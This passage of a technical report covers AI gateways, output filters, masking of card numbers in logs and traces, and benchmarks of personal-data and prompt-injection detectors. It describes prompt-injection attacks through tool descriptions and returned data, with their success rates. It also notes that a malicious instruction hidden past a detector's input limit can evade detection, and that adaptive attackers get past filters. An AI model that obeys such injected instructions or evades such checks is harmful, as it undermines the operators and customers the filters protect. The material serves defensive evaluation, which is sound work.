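Cloudflare's data filter checks the entire answer before releasing any of it, so the customer gets the filter's full protection but loses the benefit of streaming. TrueFoundry skips all output filters when an application asks for a streamed answer. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes a gateway that checks the answer after the stream has finished and sends the verdict to the application, which must decide what to do about text already on the customer's screen.

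agentgateway does not check streamed answers by default. If the operator turns checking on, the gateway collects 1,024 bytes of text, checks them, releases them and starts again. It can stop the stream when it finds a card number, but it cannot mask one. An operator who has set the response filter to mask will find that the number goes through unchanged and that the gateway records no event. LangWatch, another gateway vendor, checks each small piece of visible text and recommends that a check take no more than 50 milliseconds. If the check is slow or fails, the piece goes through.

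Cloudflare's filter for harmful content behaves differently on two of the company's interfaces. On one, it holds back the whole answer. On the other, it evaluates the streamed answer and logs the result, but the customer still receives everything. A company therefore has to test its filter with streaming on and through the interface its application uses.

### Trial modes and unavailable filters

Most of these products have a mode in which the filter records what it finds and changes nothing. Cloudflare's *Set up Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* advises customers to start in this mode, and agentgateway and TrueFoundry give similar advice. Starting this way lets the bank find out how many legitimate messages a rule would block before any customer is affected. The mode provides no protection, however, so if an operator forgets to switch it off, every card number will still reach the provider while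 the filter logs its detections.

The products also differ in what happens when a filter cannot be reached:

| Product | Filter unavailable while enforcing | Filter unavailable while only recording |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway, with an outside filter | Rejects the text by default; the operator can choose to let it through | Also rejects it by default |
| Cloudflare's harmful-content filter | Blocks the request | Lets the request through without a check |
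| TrueFoundry | Blocks the request, or lets it through if the operator has chosen to ignore errors | Lets the request through |

An agentgateway operator who turns on a filter just to observe it might be surprised when an outage at the filter's provider stops real traffic. TrueFoundry recommends ignoring errors as an intermediate step before strict enforcement. Under that setting, card numbers pass through unchecked during an outage, so the bank should at least raise an alarm when one occurs. LangWatch fails open on pieces of a streamed answer but, by default, fails closed on whole requests and responses.

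### Gateways for tool calls

A gateway for model calls does not control the tools an application uses. Preventing an incorrect refund, for example, requires a check between the application and the payment system.

Some companies now run a second gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) proposes sending all tool traffic through a gateway that authenticates each user, permits only approved tools, scans arguments and results for sensitive data, and logs every call. If a model requests an unapproved tool, the gateway replies that the tool is unavailable and an administrator can review it. PayPal has a separate system for tools, the MCP Hub, and its engineers are working on routing tool calls through the same entry point as model calls.

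The timing of checks is simpler for tool calls than for model calls. TrueFoundry's gateway completes every check on the arguments before the tool runs, so if a check fails, the tool never runs. The bank could use such a check to refuse any automatic refund above a fixed amount.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) argues that rules about who may use which tool belong in a proxy of this kind, not in the model's instructions. If the rules are in the prompt, the application has to assemble the right instructions for each user's role on every request, and the model has to obey them. A proxy keeps the rules in one file that engineers can test. The paper compares this to a database, which enforces permissions itself instead of relying on each application to request only permitted rows.

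A tool gateway also has to cover every route. The protocol lets an application start a tool server on the same computer and exchange messages with it directly, without using the network. Errico and colleagues recommend banning local tool servers that the security team hasn't reviewed. They also warn that the gateway adds delay to each tool call and can become a single point of failure, but give no measurements of the delay.

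*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the security of seven tool gateways in their default configurations. Four showed the model every available tool, and three let it search for the tools it needed. The attacks placed malicious instructions either in a tool or in the data that the model's environment returned. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they succeeded 47 per cent of the time on average when the gateway listed every tool and 31 per cent when the model had to search. The model completed ordinary tasks about equally well in both cases.

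Almost all of the improvement was in resisting attacks through tools. When the model has to search, it reads fewer tool descriptions and is less likely to encounter a malicious one. Attacks through returned data succeeded about as often with either design, because choosing which tools to display doesn't change what a legitimate tool returns. Zheng and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between individual products mean little, but the gap between the two designs appeared with both models they tried. A weaker model, GPT-5.1, often failed to use the search properly, and some of its apparent resistance to attack came from a general failure to complete tasks.

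These results fit *Where Does MCP Security End?*, in which Krakauer and Schaad (2026) took ten common risks of the protocol, listed by the software-security non-profit OWASP, and sorted them by where a control would work best. They assigned five risks to the tool server, including stolen credentials and weak authorisation. Only two belonged mainly to the gateway, namely missing audit records and tool servers the company does not know about. They judged that neither servers nor gateways could fully prevent the other three, which include malicious tool descriptions, because the protocol mixes data and instructions in the text the model reads.

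Krakauer and Schaad developed their scheme from the perspective of tool-server developers and tried it on only one product, so another analyst might classify one or two risks differently. Their conclusion about malicious tool descriptions is compatible with the benchmark results, in which a better gateway design made those attacks rarer but did not eliminate them.

### What a gateway does well

Gateways are most reliable at tasks that don't require judging what text means. A gateway needs a credential and a model name to decide whether an application may use a model, and token counts and prices to enforce a budget. It has all of this information for every request.

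The clearest benefit of a gateway is probably easier key management. A company can store vendor credentials in one place, replace them without touching any application, and withdraw a model from everyone with one change. PayPal's experience suggests that even a large company with existing systems can do this. Its engineers put the new proxy in front of the old gateway and moved functions across one at a time, and no team had to change its application.

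The next advantage is uniform policy, which Hirata points out requires no changes to application code. The bank could ban a provider or turn on a card-number pattern everywhere in an afternoon. But a policy can be too uniform for some customers. Cloudflare's data filter applies one set of rules to each gateway, so Cloudflare advises customers with varied needs to create several gateways and have the application choose between them. The bank would then rely on each team to choose the right one.

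Attribution may matter most after an incident. If a provider announced that it had lost a week of customer data, a bank with records like PayPal's could list every application that sent text to that provider through the gateway that week, which models each application used, and how much text each one sent.

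## Logs and traces: what documentation shows about copies the filter does not clean

A gateway's filter changes only the request sent to the model, not the copies in traces and logs. A bank can therefore turn on masking, confirm that its provider no longer receives card numbers, and still keep adding them to its own records.

### Why masking the request leaves the number in the records

Tracing software commonly wraps the function that an application uses to call a model, and it reads the messages before they travel to the gateway. The gateway masks only the copy it receives, and nothing sends the masked version back to the application. The trace span therefore keeps the unmasked text, even if the tracing software exports the span several seconds after the filter has run.

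MLflow's *Tracing Databricks AI Gateway* describes two ways to record the same model call. The gateway can log every request and response in a table. The application can also record the call in its own trace, next to its searches and tool calls, so a bank that uses both methods has two records to clean.

Suppose the bank runs its support assistant on Amazon Bedrock, with the filter set to mask card numbers. The bank has turned on invocation logging, and its tracing software captures content. The times below are invented to show a plausible order of events.

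| Time | Event | Form of the card number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The application saves the customer's message and opens a trace | Full number in the conversation store |
| 0.1 s | The application searches the bank's rules, and a span records the query | Full number in the span |
| 0.4 s | The application calls the model, and the tracing software copies the prompt into another span | Full number in the span |
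| 0.5 s | Bedrock's filter masks the number and passes the prompt on | The model receives a label in place of the number |
| 2.5 s | Bedrock returns the answer, with the filter's report if the application asked for one | Full number in the report |
| 2.6 s | Bedrock writes the invocation log | Full number in the log |
| 5 s | The tracing software exports its spans | Full number in the trace store |
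| A week later | A developer opens the trace to investigate a complaint | Full number on the developer's screen |

Each entry in Bedrock's invocation log holds both the request and the answer, so Bedrock can complete the entry only after the filter has run. Even so, the entry still contains the original number. Filtering before logging therefore protects the log only if the gateway logs the filtered text.

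### What gateways and filters keep

AWS's warning that the invocation log keeps original requests applies to blocked requests as well as masked ones, at least in CloudWatch, its log service. If the bank set the filter to block card numbers, the customer would get a refusal, but the log would still keep her number.

The matched-text field in the filter's report contains the real value even when the filter masked it in the prompt. AWS describes this as deliberate, because an application may need the value for its own logic. The bank's assistant, for example, might use it to look up which card the customer means. But if the tracing software records Bedrock's whole response, the card number enters the trace again, and a developer who carefully masked the prompt could easily overlook it.

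Invocation logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once a customer turns it on, it covers all supported calls in that account and region, and AWS stores the logs until the customer deletes the logging configuration. The customer chooses which kinds of content to log, including embeddings, so the log can also collect the bank's search queries. The log can contain a lot of personal data, but it omits calls made through some of Bedrock's other endpoints.

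AWS advises customers to protect invocation logs with CloudWatch's masking, which applies only to text in CloudWatch. Bedrock puts any request body over 100 kilobytes in a separate file in S3, AWS's file storage, and leaves only a reference in the log entry. A conversation with several long retrieved documents could exceed that limit, and the bank would then have to protect the file separately.

Cloudflare's gateway records detections more cautiously. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, when the data filter finds a match, the log entry records the identifiers of the matching rules and whether the match was in the request or the response. The filter also reports identifiers to the application, so a developer can find out which rule matched without receiving the card number. The log entry may still include the full prompt and answer, because Cloudflare turns logging on by default. The gateway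 also logs the calls its harmful-content filter makes to evaluate text.

An application can add a header to a request to make Cloudflare log only metadata, such as the model, the amount of text and the cost. The header does not affect Logpush, a feature that exports logs to other storage, so the bank has to configure those exports separately. With another header, any of the forty teams can turn logging on for its own application's requests, even after an administrator has turned it off for the whole gateway.

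*Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* describes a broader record that Databricks is testing for its gateway. A single table receives the traffic of every model and tool service behind the gateway, and every span includes the requester's identity and the full request. Only the table's owner can read it at first, but other administrators of the same rank can grant themselves access. A user who gets access without a row filter can read the traces of every service. The table grows indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention policy, and Databricks recommends setting one before turning the feature on in production.

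A filter that runs inside the application can also create more copies. NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content* explains that NeMo Guardrails, an open-source filter library, records the customer's message in its traces when content capture is on. It does so once for the whole request, once for each check and once for each model call. If two checks each send the message to a model and then allow it, one trace contains six copies: one for the request, two for the checks, two for the checks' model calls and one for the main model call.

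When a check blocks an answer, the trace records both the refusal the customer received and the raw answer the filter withheld. This helps developers see why the check fired, but it also preserves the text the bank judged unfit to release. NVIDIA leaves content capture off by default. Operators can turn it on or off across all their services with one environment variable, which overrides each application's own setting.

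### What tracing software records by default

Developers who turn on content capture in OpenTelemetry can put the messages directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where no privacy rules apply or the trace store complies with them, such as in testing before release. Or they can store the text elsewhere and put only a reference in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data in production. With separate storage, the bank could let many engineers read the traces and only a few read the conversations.

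Separate storage can collect more than developers expect. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in a hundred, to save money. OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing software call the upload function whether or not it keeps the trace. Unless the bank's developers make the function follow the sampling decision, it could save the text of every conversation while the trace store holds only 1 per cent of the requests. The function can also alter messages before the tracing software records them, so it is a convenient place to mask card numbers.

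These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and by 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry also specifies that existing tracing software should keep producing the older format unless a developer selects the new one. Two applications at the same bank can therefore store the same message under different field names, and a masking rule written for one name will miss the other.

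### Four remedies compared

Masking a trace does not change what the provider receives. According to Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export*, it does not change what tools receive either. A developer who sees asterisks in a trace might wrongly conclude that the provider received them too.

For its own records, the bank can act at four points:

| Where the bank masks | Who can still see the original | For how long | Main cost | What the bank has to trust |
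|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the application, before export | The application itself, and any other tracing tool it feeds | Usually seconds in memory; longer in any other tool | Masking code in every application, and no original to return to | Each team's code and its choice of fields |
| At ingestion, as traces reach the server | Administrators of the server and its storage | Until the bank deletes the raw files | A masking service that can handle all the traffic | The connection, the masking service and its behaviour on failure |
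| In redacted copies of stored traces | Administrators and the redaction job | 90 days in Databricks' example, then up to 13 more | About twice the storage, and one masking pass per record | Access rules and the detector |
| At read time | Administrators and anyone with permission to see unmasked data | As long as the raw records exist | With Databricks' design, a masking pass for every query | Access rules and the detector |

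### Masking in the application

Databricks' software for this purpose runs functions that the bank's developers write. These functions change each span, including those that other software libraries create inside the application, before the software exports the trace. This is the only one of the four remedies that can keep the original out of the tracing system altogether.

This requires the bank to write code. Databricks publishes a sample that hides a ten-digit account number, with separate helper functions for message text, tool calls and model responses because each has its own format. The sample is written for a tool that takes a customer's name and returns her account number, so it hides the tool's output but not its input. In the bank's assistant, the card number is part of the input, so a developer who copied the sample and changed only the pattern would leave the number in the tool's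 span.

Search patterns can match too little or too much. Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* gives a Python example for card numbers that matches runs of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces and hyphens, so it would also remove a fourteen-digit order reference that a developer might need. The JavaScript example matches only four groups of four digits, so it would miss a fifteen-digit American Express number.

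Langfuse's older masking function covers only data the application records through Langfuse's own software. In June Langfuse (2026) released a function that also covers spans from other tracing libraries. If the new function crashes, Langfuse drops the whole batch of spans, so the bank loses some traces but does not expose the text through that route. If the function is slow, for example because it calls another service, spans queue up.

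The new function changes only the spans going to Langfuse, so a second monitoring product connected to the same application receives the originals. It also changes only a span's attributes (its named fields), not its events (timestamped entries inside the span). NVIDIA's library stores captured messages as events by default, so a bank that sent those spans to Langfuse could have a working masking function and still export the card number, unless it switched the library to the newer format.

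Companies that buy software with built-in redaction still need to check what it covers. *PII and secrets redaction*, from the monitoring software vendor Grafana, describes a feature that scans text before exporting it. Companies have to turn it on, and by default it skips users' messages in case a user pasted something on purpose. It looks for passwords, access keys and email addresses, so the bank customer's card number would stay in the exported text even if the bank extended the scan to her messages. For other personal data, Grafana directs companies to its separate filters on the path to the model.

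### Masking as traces arrive

With central masking, the bank doesn't have to depend on forty teams. It can, for example, send all traces through an OpenTelemetry Collector, a separate program that can alter them before passing them to the trace store. The card number still leaves the application, so Langfuse advises customers to secure the connection and run the Collector inside a trusted part of the network.

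Langfuse also sells server-side masking to customers who run their own Langfuse server. The server sends each trace to a masking service that the bank provides, then processes whatever the service returns. According to Langfuse's *Data Masking*, the server writes incoming events to a storage bucket before it calls the masking service. The masked version goes into the database that developers search, but the originals remain in the bucket until the bank deletes them. Langfuse's general guide nevertheless presents server-side masking as a way to ensure that nothing unmasked can be stored.

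The default failure setting also weakens the guarantee. If the masking service returns an error or takes longer than half a second to respond, the server retries, then stores the trace unmasked and writes a warning to its own log. The bank can set the server to drop such traces instead, but it would then lose records during an outage of the masking service, possibly just when engineers want them. For card numbers, dropping the traces seems better, since the bank can usually reproduce a fault but cannot be sure who has read an exposed record.

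Older applications can bypass the masking service because Langfuse applies it only to traces that arrive through its OpenTelemetry endpoint. Traces sent to the earlier endpoint go straight into storage. By the test for bypasses, the bank would have to close that route before it could rely on the service.

### Redacted copies of stored traces

Databricks' *PII redaction from OTel traces reference* describes a full design for a company that already stores unmasked traces. The company first restricts the raw tables to administrators and the account that runs the redaction job. Every fifteen minutes or every hour, the job reads the new rows, masks the chosen types of personal data and writes the result to new tables. Developers and analysts can access only the masked tables.

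Storage roughly doubles while both the original and masked records exist, but the job masks each record only once and queries on the masked records are fast. Databricks recommends this design for most companies, partly because authorised staff can still debug with the original records.

The original lasts longer than the retention setting suggests. In Databricks' example, the raw rows expire after 90 days. Up to 6 days can pass between expiry and permanent deletion, and the platform's default retention period for deleted data adds 7 more:

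90 + 6 + 7 = 103 days.

A card number recorded on 1 January could remain until 14 April. Databricks does not guarantee the exact timing of automatic deletion, and it advises companies with strict legal deadlines to schedule deletion themselves. Companies can also turn off automatic deletion by setting the retention period to 0.

The design deletes old rows from the raw tables but not from the redacted ones. If the detector misses a card number, the copy that most people can read may remain after the original is deleted. The sample code also masks the main contents of spans and logs but copies annotations, such as tags and assessments of the answers, unchanged, on the assumption that they contain no personal data. If a reviewer pasted the customer's message into an annotation to explain what went wrong, the card number would appear in the redacted table.

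The masking function uses a language model, so the full text of every trace goes to another model. The bank would need to know who runs that model and whether they store the text.

### Redaction at read time

Databricks' alternative stores no second copy. Developers query a view, a saved query that runs the masking function on the raw rows each time someone uses it. New traces are available at once, and changes to the masking rules immediately apply to old records too.

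The drawback of the view is that it masks the same text again each time someone reads it. If the bank has one million spans and an analyst runs a daily report over all of them for 90 days, the redacted-copy design masks one million spans and the view masks 90 million. The view uses less computation only if people read the average span less than once. Databricks therefore suggests it for data that people seldom query, or as a temporary measure while a company sets up the redacted tables.

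CloudWatch, which can store Bedrock's invocation logs, detects sensitive values when a log entry arrives and masks them when someone reads it. AWS's *Help protect sensitive log data with masking* states that the masking applies wherever data leaves the log, including searches and exports to other services. According to AWS's *PutDataProtectionPolicy*, readers see asterisks in place of the values, but anyone with a particular permission can request the originals.

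CloudWatch masks only log entries that arrive after the customer turns masking on. If a bank found card numbers in its invocation log and then turned masking on, those numbers would remain readable, and the bank would have to delete the old entries or restrict access to them separately.

An attacker who took over an administrator's account could read the originals under either read-time design. Databricks' redacted-copy approach carries the same risk until the raw rows are gone. Masking in the application removes that risk from the tracing system, but the original is not kept.

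### The case for keeping the original text

Some engineers and security staff argue that companies should keep unredacted records. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes captured messages as valuable for debugging. Bhatnagar's AWS guide, *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, calls collecting full invocation logs a best practice. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for risky settings, treats missing invocation logs as a risk, because prompt injection or a stolen credential might go unnoticed. It also recommends encrypting those logs and limiting access and retention.

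The argument for keeping unredacted values is weakest for debugging, at least for card numbers. When a customer complains that the assistant refunded the wrong charge, the developer needs the order of events, the amounts, the transaction references and the model's tool call. Langfuse points out that replacing only the sensitive value keeps a trace readable, because a developer can still see that the customer mentioned a card.

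However, masking can hide some faults. If the model swapped two digits when it copied the card number into the tool call, the right number and the wrong one would both appear as asterisks. Databricks' design lists an alternative, hashing, which replaces each value with a code computed from it. The same number always gets the same code, so a developer who saw two different codes would know that the numbers differed.

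An ordinary hash would be a poor choice for card numbers. The first six digits of a sixteen-digit number identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit computed from the others. An attacker who knows the issuer has only nine digits to guess, or a billion possibilities, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. The bank would have to use a keyed hash, which also requires a secret key, and store the key away from the traces.

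Auditing is a better reason to keep records, but it may not require the full text. An auditor may need to know who called which model, what rule applied and whether the bank issued a refund. Databricks' unified trace table contains the full text of requests, but it isn't suitable as the official record because the gateway doesn't guarantee delivery of every trace. The table may also omit requests that the gateway refused for lack of permission, which an auditor might particularly want. Databricks tells customers to keep using its separate audit logs for compliance.

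The strongest reason to keep text in logs is to investigate attacks. To learn how a malicious document made the assistant request a refund, an investigator needs the document's wording, and nobody can predict which words will matter. Metadata would show that the assistant called the refund tool at 14:02, but not the sentence that caused the call. Deleting all the text would usually end such an investigation, while masking card numbers would rarely hinder it.

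Metadata-only logging is therefore a good default for routine measurement of costs, delays and error rates, but a poor one for systems that can move money. Several products already work this way. Grafana's plugins for coding assistants, for example, send only the model name, the amount of text, tool names and timing unless the user agrees to share more. The bank probably also needs the text of its support assistant's conversations, with card numbers masked before export.

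If the bank also wants to keep originals for investigations, restricting access limits casual reading but still depends on the administrators. Encryption can further narrow who can read them. Cloudflare's related product for ordinary web traffic can log a redacted match with 75 bytes of surrounding text, encrypted with a key the customer supplies, so that only someone with the customer's private key can read it. The product can also export the entire web request for companies that need complete evidence, but without this encryption.

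If the bank relies on short retention, the right period depends on how quickly people discover problems. The customer in the example complained after a week, so with a three-day limit the bank would have deleted the evidence before anyone knew to look for it. The bank could keep originals for 30 days and copy those connected with an open complaint to a restricted case file. It would also need to allow for deletion delays, since under Databricks' default settings data with a 30-day limit can remain for 43 days.

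## Controlled tests of content filters: accuracy, false alarms and delay

Software can mask a value at the gateway, in a trace or in stored records only if the value is first detected. Researchers tested dozens of detectors in 2025 and 2026, and the same detector often did well on one collection of text and badly on another. A bank therefore cannot assume that a detector will be as accurate on its own customers' messages as it was in published tests.

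### How detectors find sensitive text

The simplest detector matches a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. For card numbers, software can add the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A valid number gives a multiple of 10; for example, the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30. Only one in ten random digit strings passes, so the checksum would remove about 90 per cent of the false alarms that sixteen-digit order references cause. But it also rejects a card number with one mistyped digit, even though the text still reveals the other fifteen.

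Patterns for passwords and access keys raise many more false alarms, because harmless strings can look just as random. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested detectors on problem reports from GitHub. Patterns alone found every secret, but only 6.8 per cent of the strings they flagged were secrets. A trained model raised that share to 92 per cent and missed 7 per cent of the secrets.

Names and addresses have no fixed format, so filters can use named-entity recognition to find them. A model trained on labelled text uses the surrounding words to mark each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines such a model with patterns for card numbers and other identifiers.

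Other trained classifiers learn the categories their developers label. Some score each word, so the filter can mask only the flagged part of a message. Most prompt-injection classifiers give the whole text a single score, so the filter can only block it or let it through. In either case, the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

A language model can also act as a judge by answering a written question about the text, such as whether a document tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. This needs no training examples, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried four wordings with a Llama model. Depending on the wording, the model caught 11 to 93 per cent of attacks and flagged 1.4 to 18.9 per cent of harmless prompts. The wording that caught the most attacks also flagged 91 per cent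 of the harmless emails in one collection.

### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

Suppose 1,000 customers each send the bank's assistant one message, and 200 of the messages include a card number. A filter flags 190 of those 200 messages and 40 of the other 800.

- Recall is the share of sensitive messages that the filter flags: 190 / 200 = 95 per cent.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 190 / 230 = 83 per cent.
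- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags: 40 / 800 = 5 per cent.

Lowering a filter's threshold raises recall and usually produces more false alarms. Many papers report only F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. F1 doesn't show whether a filter's errors are mostly misses or false alarms, and a bank may care much more about one than the other.

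### Tests on personal data

Customers' messages are usually messier than test data. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared three systems at Halmstad University: Presidio, spaCy (a named-entity tool) and Qwen2.5-3B (a small language model). They used 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones with typing errors, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio's recall on card numbers fell from 90 per cent on tidy text to 70 per cent on messy text because unusual spacing broke its patterns, but it still found every US social security number.

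The language model's recall on card numbers fell from 100 to 54 per cent, largely because it labelled them as social security numbers. That mistake would be harmless if the bank masked both types, but serious if it blocked card numbers and only logged social security numbers. The model also returned unreadable output for 2.5 per cent of the messy examples, so a bank using it would have to decide whether to block those messages. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled hand-written templates with invented values, so the drop between the two sets is more informative than the exact percentages.

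Results also vary with the type of data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a study at the software company ServiceNow, tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data. For the most sensitive group, which includes health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth, Presidio's recall was 7 per cent. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model built to find personal data, reached 57 per cent, and two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 74 and 77 per cent. Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may mention religion or illness more plainly than real people do.

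Presidio found only 2 per cent of partial values, such as initials or the last digits of an identifier, while the two language models found 78 and 84 per cent. Like AWS's filter, the language models would therefore probably flag card numbers that the bank had deliberately truncated.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, by Hsu and Berlin (2026) of Cisco, reports the largest differences between languages. It compares Cisco's own detector with three others. Every detector's threshold was set so that, for each type of data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Cisco's detector found 100 per cent of invented card, social security and tax numbers in English but only 65 per cent in Hindi, while NVIDIA's found 66 per cent in English and 41 per cent in Hindi. Cisco's weak score in Hindi is more credible because the company had an interest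 in a good result.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) gives results from an independent test on business text at Florida State University. On English customer-support messages, OpenAI's filter had 84 per cent recall and 46 per cent precision. On English financial documents, recall fell to 49 per cent and precision rose to 64 per cent. The filter recognised formatted account numbers well but missed personal details in ordinary prose, such as the name of someone's employer.

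Uppala counted an answer as correct only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so some of these errors would still have hidden the value. Uppala also tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40 to 55 per cent outside finance. Those figures are the share of the filter's flagged passages that were wrong, not the share of harmless messages it would flag.

### How labels change the score

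A detector's score also depends on how the test data is labelled. One public dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data to require evidence from the context. Cisco's detector produced the same output in both cases, but its recall for social security numbers was 24 per cent under the old labels and 92 per cent under the new ones. In the model card for its filter, OpenAI (2026) also reports that reviewers found many apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset.

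Presidio detected 90 per cent of card numbers in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tidy text but none in *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several public datasets. The bank would learn more by labelling a few hundred of its own messages according to its own policy, such as whether the last four digits count.

### Long documents

Even a high recall leaves many documents exposed if each contains many sensitive values. If a filter has recall *r*, a document contains *n* values and the filter misses each independently, the probability that at least one gets through is

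1 − *r*ⁿ.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested tools on invented contracts, letters and medical records. The British documents contained about 26 sensitive values each. If misses are independent, a tool with 99 per cent recall has a 23 per cent chance of leaking at least one value from such a document. Reducing that chance to 2 per cent would require about 99.92 per cent recall.

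In the test, the best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 58 per cent of the British documents and 61 per cent of the Russian ones. Beskorovainyi's own tool did so in 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. However, Beskorovainyi had developed it on earlier documents from the same generator, so it would probably do worse on a real bank's files.

### Tests on prompt injection

Prompt-injection detectors have to distinguish malicious instructions from the ordinary instructions common in business text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology compared fifteen detectors and two language-model judges on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

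For the first two, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. For five of the detectors, the table gives false alarms at the detector's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | Attacks caught in τ-bench | Attacks caught in BIPIA |
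|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though none of the attacks Liu used to test it. Horizon-Labs's training data included no attacks from the three benchmarks, but it did include tool results with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on text similar in form to its training data. A detector's score on chat messages is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the bank's transaction records.

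False alarms accumulate over a task, as misses do over a long document. An AgentDojo task averages about 3.5 tool results, so a detector that flags 30 per cent of them would stop roughly 71 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.7³·⁵). This is close to the 69 per cent Liu found for ProtectAI v2. The flagged results contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

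The detectors in Liu's test also have input limits of between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and most ignore anything beyond their limit. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction at the end of a long document. Software can split the document and check each part, but each additional check could raise a false alarm.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors as gateway filters, which either block a prompt or forward it. One had an F1 above 0.98 on text like its training data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics. A customer asking whether someone has hacked her account might write something similar. Extra training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had prepared themselves, but reduced them much less on prompts from public collections. The researchers chose the harmless prompts to provoke errors, so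 everyday false-alarm rates should be lower. The test covered only single messages in English.

Retrieved help pages can cause the same confusion because they are largely instructions. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 90 per cent of attacks but flagged 69 per cent of harmless text, mostly documentation and how-to guides. A set of simple patterns caught 69 per cent of attacks and flagged 13 per cent of harmless text.

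More capable models still face a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on web pages containing attacks, each paired with a clean copy. A web-browsing agent had encountered most of the attacks on live websites. The research team came from Perplexity, which runs such an agent, and two universities. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4 to 5 per cent of clean pages, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 to 15 per cent. The accuracy figures for pages in their original web format imply that Opus 5.5 caught about 80 per cent of attacks and GPT-6 Astra about 97 per cent.

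Those detection rates may be too high. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a set of patterns, then kept those that three leading models mostly classified as attacks. The test therefore could not include any attack that all of these tools missed.

Recent evaluations have found that attackers who adapt to a known filter get past it much more often than fixed test attacks do, so Liu treats every detection rate in the study as an upper bound.

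### Why most alarms can be false

The filter in the earlier example had a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and 83 per cent of its alarms were real because one message in five contained a card number. Attacks are probably much rarer. If the bank receives 10,000 requests and 1 per cent are attacks, a filter with the same rates catches 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are real.

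In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

If attacks make up 0.1 per cent of requests, the same filter's precision falls below 2 per cent. If attacks make up 1 per cent, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 per cent for half of its alarms to be real.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, reports a precision of 22.7 per cent at the same 1 per cent share of attacks. Ge calculated this from a laboratory test in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether an agent's tool calls matched its task. On the Chinese version of the test, the model caught 93.0 per cent of 457 malicious calls and flagged 3.2 per cent of 464 harmless ones. Precision was higher than in the bank example only because the false-positive rate was lower; recall was slightly worse.

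The calculated precision is uncertain because the 3.2 per cent false-positive rate corresponds to only 15 false alarms. Sampling error alone would allow a precision of about 15 to 32 per cent. When the same calls were machine-translated into English, the false-positive rate was 12.3 per cent and the calculated precision fell to 7.3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini had also written the test examples, which may have made the harmless ones unusually easy for it to classify. The calculation is still valid, but the bank should use its own false-positive rate.

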